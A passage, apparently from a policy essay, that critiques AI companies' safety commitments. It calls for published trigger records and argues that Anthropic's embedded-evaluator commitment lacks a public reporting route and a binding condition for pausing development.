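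Finally, someone has to publish a record of each time the company reached the trigger, what it did and how long it waited. The record should include every change to the promise, with the old wording beside the new. Otherwise a company can weaken a rule just before it would have broken it, and truthfully say it followed its policy.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators does well on one of these tests, because the access Amodei describes is much broader than METR had when it investigated OpenAI's agents. It is less certain that the commitment would produce a published record. In his summary, Amodei makes evaluators responsible for reporting incidents but doesn't specify who would receive the reports or whether the public would see them.

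The commitment sets no condition under which Anthropic must slow down. Evaluators could find a model dangerous, and Anthropic could carry on without breaking the commitment. To fix that, the company would have to name the test result at which it would stop and let someone else decide when it could start again. It could lose customers by stopping, so people would learn a lot from whether it kept its word.
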